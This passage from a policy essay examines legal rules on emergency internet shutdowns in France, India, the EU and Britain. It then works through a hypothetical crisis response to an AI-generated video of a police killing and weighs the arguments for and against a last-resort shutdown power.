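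France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2025), was more flexible about legality. Riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, on May 13, 2024, over a plan to change who could vote in its elections. Several people died, armed groups set up roadblocks and prisoners mutinied. The next day the prime minister decided to block TikTok, which stayed blocked from May 15 to May 29.

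France's state-of-emergency law lets the interior minister block online services that incite or glorify terrorism, but the prime minister ordered the block for a different reason. The court nevertheless accepted its legal basis. Under case law dating from the First World War, officials may take measures outside their normal powers in "exceptional circumstances", and the court considered this doctrine well enough established to be foreseeable. heise online's *Without a law* emphasizes that the government can now block a social network without a specific statute. The ruling stretches the idea of a foreseeable law, because a doctrine that allows whatever measures a situation requires gives people little idea of when an app might be blocked.

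The court would accept such a block on three conditions, set out in *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*. The block must be essential for dealing with particularly serious events. There must be no immediately available technical alternative that would do less harm. The block may last only as long as officials need to find and introduce an alternative.

The prime minister met the first two conditions, because TikTok's algorithms were spreading calls for violence very quickly and officials had no other technical means available. The block failed the third because it had no end date and depended only on whether the disorder continued. A lawful order might have blocked TikTok for a fixed period, such as three days, while officials worked with the company to disable certain features. The court considered whether TikTok could worsen the riots but didn't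 require evidence that blocking it would reduce them.

The court also annulled the block only ten months after it had ended. In *TikTok in New Caledonia*, the court explains that its urgent-applications judge had refused to intervene in May 2024 because the claimants hadn't shown that the block was causing them immediate, concrete harm. La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia*, written by one of the claimants, says the judge also relied on the government's assurance that the block would soon end. The state had to pay €3,000 in each of the three cases. Such small payments and such a late ruling give a government little reason to hesitate, so an emergency plan needs outside review while the network is still off.

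### Current emergency rules

India's telecom suspension rules, in force since November 2024, include some of what the Supreme Court required. Officials must publish each order with its reasons, and no order can last more than 15 days. A committee must review each order within five days, but its members are senior civil servants, and a shutdown of a few hours will be over before they meet. Officials can also issue a new order when the old one expires, as they did in Delhi in July 2026.

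India regulates AI-made content separately. Since February 20, 2026, platforms have had to label it and to remove unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36. Although three hours is a quick turnaround for a company, it is a long time during a riot. It also leaves little time to contest an order to remove a real video.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) presents the crisis mechanism in the EU's Digital Services Act as a way to make large platforms adapt their recommendations and promote official information. Under Article 36, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to assess and reduce their part in a serious threat to public security or public health. Each platform chooses its own measures, and the requirement lasts up to three months and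 can be extended once. The Commission must first get a recommendation from a board of national regulators, so it is unlikely to act the same night a rumor appears. It doesn't seem to have used the power yet.

Britain has gone furthest in planning for the first hours of a crisis. *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on June 9, is the final decision by Ofcom, the communications regulator, on measures it had proposed a year earlier. It defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the UK and that probably resulted from, or will probably lead to, a surge in certain illegal content or content harmful to children. This definition can include a local riot.

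Platforms covered by the measures should write a protocol in advance. It should list the warning signs they will watch for, such as police information, news reports or a jump in complaints, and name a response team senior enough to make quick decisions. Once a large platform decides a crisis is under way, it should open a direct channel for the police. When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that is sooner, each platform should record its key decisions and assess how well the protocol worked.

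The protocol is cheap. Ofcom's estimates for a large platform total £14,400 to £47,000 for writing the protocol, training a team, setting up the police channel and analyzing one crisis. The total excludes the cost of moving moderators from other work.

Ofcom's measures are recommendations, so platforms can meet their legal duties in other ways. Each platform also decides whether a crisis exists. The measures cover false information only if it is illegal or harmful to children. A realistic fake of a police killing might count as violent content that platforms must keep from children, but adults could still share it. Ofcom says widening the measures to cover other misinformation would exceed its legal powers. It accepts that platforms acting quickly may remove more lawful posts by mistake, but considers this likely to be proportionate because crises are rare.

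DSIT's *Online Safety Act* (2026), a page from Britain's technology ministry, records that Ofcom submitted the draft amendments on June 12. Parliament has 40 days to reject them, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, according to Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice*. Ofcom expected this to happen in autumn 2026, according to its *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026). When unrest followed a knife attack in Belfast on June 8, Ofcom could only remind platforms in writing of their existing duties.

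| Rule | Who decides | Main limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, telecom suspension | Senior home-affairs officials | 15 days per order | In force since November 2024 |
| India, AI-made content | Courts and government | Applies only to platforms | In force since February 2026 |
| EU crisis mechanism | European Commission | Three months, extendable once | In force; apparently unused |
| UK crisis protocols | Each platform | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Final decision June 2026; due in force autumn 2026 |
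| France, exceptional circumstances | Prime minister | Only until a milder measure is ready | Case law, confirmed April 2025 |

### Recommendations for an AI crisis plan

CETaS wants the British government to have a crisis plan specifically for AI. Horton reports that its main recommendations are indicators for monitoring AI threats, severity thresholds for officials to use in deciding when to escalate, and formal arrangements for sharing data with AI companies. CETaS also wants chatbots to show prominent warnings when people ask about an unfolding event. It asks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, to create channels for sharing threat intelligence.

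Two more recommendations deal with causes. CETaS wants Ofcom to examine how people make money from AI-made disinformation, which would address sites like Channel3Now. According to The Independent, CETaS also wants the government to give schools, universities and the public guidance on checking facts. None of these recommendations involves cutting internet access.

Severity thresholds would fill a gap in Ofcom's measures, under which two platforms could reach opposite conclusions about the same riot. In The House's *The government must protect our democracy from serious information incidents*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact similarly proposes a national framework for information incidents, run by a new Information Resilience Unit, with one set of thresholds for government, regulators and platforms. The government is already reviewing the crisis powers in the Online Safety Act. Andy Cooke,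 the former head of the police inspectorate, said the act had "little or no bearing" on the real-time effects of online posts in fast-moving disorder, according to Newswav's *Tech firms must act to stop spread of illegal content*.

One set of thresholds would make the response faster and more consistent, but one government office would then decide whether a crisis exists, instead of many companies. That office should have some independence from ministers and the police, particularly when a rumor is about them.

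### A worked case: a fake video of a police killing

Suppose that at 18:00 someone posts a video of two police officers shooting a young man outside a bus station in a city of 500,000 people. The video is AI-generated, but the authorities don't know that yet. By 20:00, crowds have gathered.

The police can't rule on the video because they are the ones accused. In this plan, the independent body that investigates complaints against the police has an investigator on call every night. At 18:20, after several people have sent the video to a tip line, the investigator starts checking it. The police hand over dispatch logs, vehicle locations and body-camera footage. If these show no shot, that is only weak evidence that police shot no one, because officers who had killed someone unlawfully might not report it. The investigator also asks the hospitals and the ambulance service about gunshot wounds,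 gets the bus station's security footage, and sends a volunteer and a local reporter to film the spot.

At 18:30 the investigator makes a first statement, saying that they have seen the video and are checking it, that someone is on the way to the bus station, and that the next update will come at 19:00 even if there is nothing new. The investigator doesn't call the video fake, so the statement will still be accurate if the video turns out to be real.

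At 18:30 the city's crisis coordinator also asks platforms for measures that don't depend on whether the video is real. The platforms lower forwarding limits, show accuracy prompts, stop recommending the video to people who don't follow the account that posted it, and keep copies and upload records. Chatbots tell users the video is unconfirmed and link to the investigator's page. The coordinator does not ask for deletion, because deleting a real video could help hide a killing.

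Platforms remove posts that name the supposed officers or give their addresses. Stockwell describes how, after the shooting of Charlie Kirk, amateur detectives used AI to sharpen blurry FBI pictures of the suspect, and the software changed the person's face and shirt. Someone could sharpen the officers' faces in the fake the same way and then mistake a real officer for one of them.

By 19:15 the investigator has continuous footage showing that nothing happened outside the station, and no hospital has a matching patient. The investigator publishes the footage with the finding so people can judge for themselves. Platforms attach the finding to the video and its variants, and notify users who have already shared them.

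Several people then have to repeat the finding, since no single source has everyone's trust. In polling for Full Fact about whom people would trust most in a major national emergency, 17% of British adults chose none of the listed institutions, which included the police, local authorities and the media. For example, a bus driver who was there all evening, a doctor from the hospital and a religious leader who has seen the footage could go on local radio.

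By 20:00 about 400 people are standing outside police headquarters, most of them peaceful. The size of the crowd alone doesn't trigger any restrictions, because people have a right to protest, even over a false story. The coordinator sends nearby phones an alert with the finding, a link to the footage and a list of open streets. Cutting mobile data now would stop the crowd from watching the footage.

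The table lists the triggers. The time limits are examples, and a real city would have to adjust them to its own police numbers and languages.

| Trigger | Response | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent reports of a video that could provoke violence | Verification, first statement within 30 minutes, temporary sharing limits | Investigator and coordinator; platforms choose whether to agree | After three hours, or at once if the video is real |
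| People gather or threaten a target because of it | Phone alert, radio, guards at likely targets | Coordinator and police | When the threat passes |
| Violence begins, or posts direct people to a target | Removal of those posts and suspension of groups organizing attacks | Police ask; platforms decide; investigator logs each request | When the attacks stop |
| Attackers use one service to reach victims faster than police can protect them, and the company can't or won't act | Local throttling or a local block of that service | Judge | After six hours at most |

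Suppose that at 20:40 part of the crowd burns a police car and members of a messaging group share an officer's address. This meets the plan's third trigger. Users report the group, the platform suspends it, and police move the officer's family. The fourth trigger would require something worse, such as attackers using the same app to move between many homes while the company ignored every request. Even then, the plan allows only a local restriction on that app.

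India's three-hour rule would come too late here. If the government ordered the video's removal at 18:30, platforms would have until 21:30 to comply. In the earlier delay example, the number of sharers would already have grown sixteenfold by 20:00.

If the video had been real, the investigator would have confirmed the death through the same checks and opened a case, and the sharing limits would have ended immediately. The limits also end if the checks are inconclusive after three hours, because otherwise the authorities could suppress a real video indefinitely by never finishing their investigation.

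These measures work only if people prepare for them. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) describes a project by the think tank Demos and CETaS in which experts worked through invented crises to test possible interventions. One scenario was a banking panic fed by false reports, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security*. A city could rehearse the bus-station case twice, once with a fake video and once with a real one, without telling participants which was real. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also recommends showing people common kinds of fakes in advance so that they recognize them.

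### Minimum terms for a cut

Any law that allows a shutdown should require officials to publish the order before or when it takes effect. The order should name the official responsible, the specific threat, the evidence for it and the milder measures already tried. "Misinformation" alone should not be enough to justify an order. The order should also list the towers or services affected, because signals cross district boundaries and people need to know where they can still connect.

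An emergency internet shutdown should end automatically after a few hours. Extending it should require new evidence and a new decision by a judge, and the law should set a fixed limit on total shutdown time for the whole emergency. Without that limit, officials could keep renewing a six-hour shutdown for months.

During a shutdown, calls, text messages, emergency numbers and phone alerts must keep working, along with connections for hospitals, ambulances and payments. Operators should test these exemptions beforehand, since Uganda's list seemed reasonable but failed in practice. Reporters and fact-checkers need access too, but a government shouldn't choose which ones get it. Restricting a single app or slowing video avoids most of these problems.

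A judge should approve an internet shutdown in advance. Judges can be on call at night, as many already are for search warrants. Within a day, a panel that includes people from outside government should review whether the shutdown is still needed. People who suffered losses should be able to sue afterward without proving urgency.

Officials should record how likely they think violence is with and without a shutdown. Operators should log when each tower or service went off and came back. Police, hospitals and independent monitors should record the time and place of attacks, deaths and delayed ambulances inside and outside the shutdown area, and count violence by security forces separately.

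Even with good records, researchers can't tell from one shutdown whether shutdowns work. If shutdowns lower the risk of a riot from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 80 emergencies with a shutdown and 80 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If shutdowns lower the risk from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 of each. Governments would have to pool records in a common format for years.

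Randomly choosing which emergencies get a shutdown would remove the selection effect, but if officials are willing to withhold a shutdown at random, it's hard to argue that it is necessary. Researchers could instead compare shutdown requests that judges narrowly approved with those they narrowly refused. The emergencies in the two groups should be fairly similar, though there may be too few of them for a firm answer.

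### For and against a last-resort power

Supporters of a last-resort power can point out that governments improvise when they don't have one. France had no suitable statute, so its prime minister relied on a doctrine with few fixed limits. A law with a time limit and judicial oversight would have constrained the prime minister more. Supporters can also argue that officials shouldn't be powerless when attackers coordinate killings through an app whose owner doesn't respond to the government.

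Governments that can legally shut down the internet don't always abuse that power. British ministers have had legal authority since 2003 to have networks suspended for public safety, but they left the internet on during the 2024 riots.

Opponents reply that the government judging the danger often has something to hide, and that it can always use the possibility of an AI-made fake as an excuse. Legal limits also tend to weaken once shutdowns become routine. In India, officials still leave orders unpublished or renew them repeatedly, despite a Supreme Court ruling and a time limit on each order. Shutdowns also become easier to order once operators have rehearsed one.

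Opponents of blackouts have the better argument. A blackout disables most of the tools in the bus-station plan and can hide killings by the police or army, and there is no good evidence that it reduces riots. The arguments are more evenly balanced for a local block of one app, approved by a judge and limited to a few hours. The case for such a block depends mainly on whether judges can refuse a government request and the government will obey. In a country where officials already ignore court rulings on shutdowns, a new law would probably give them another legal excuse without restraining them.
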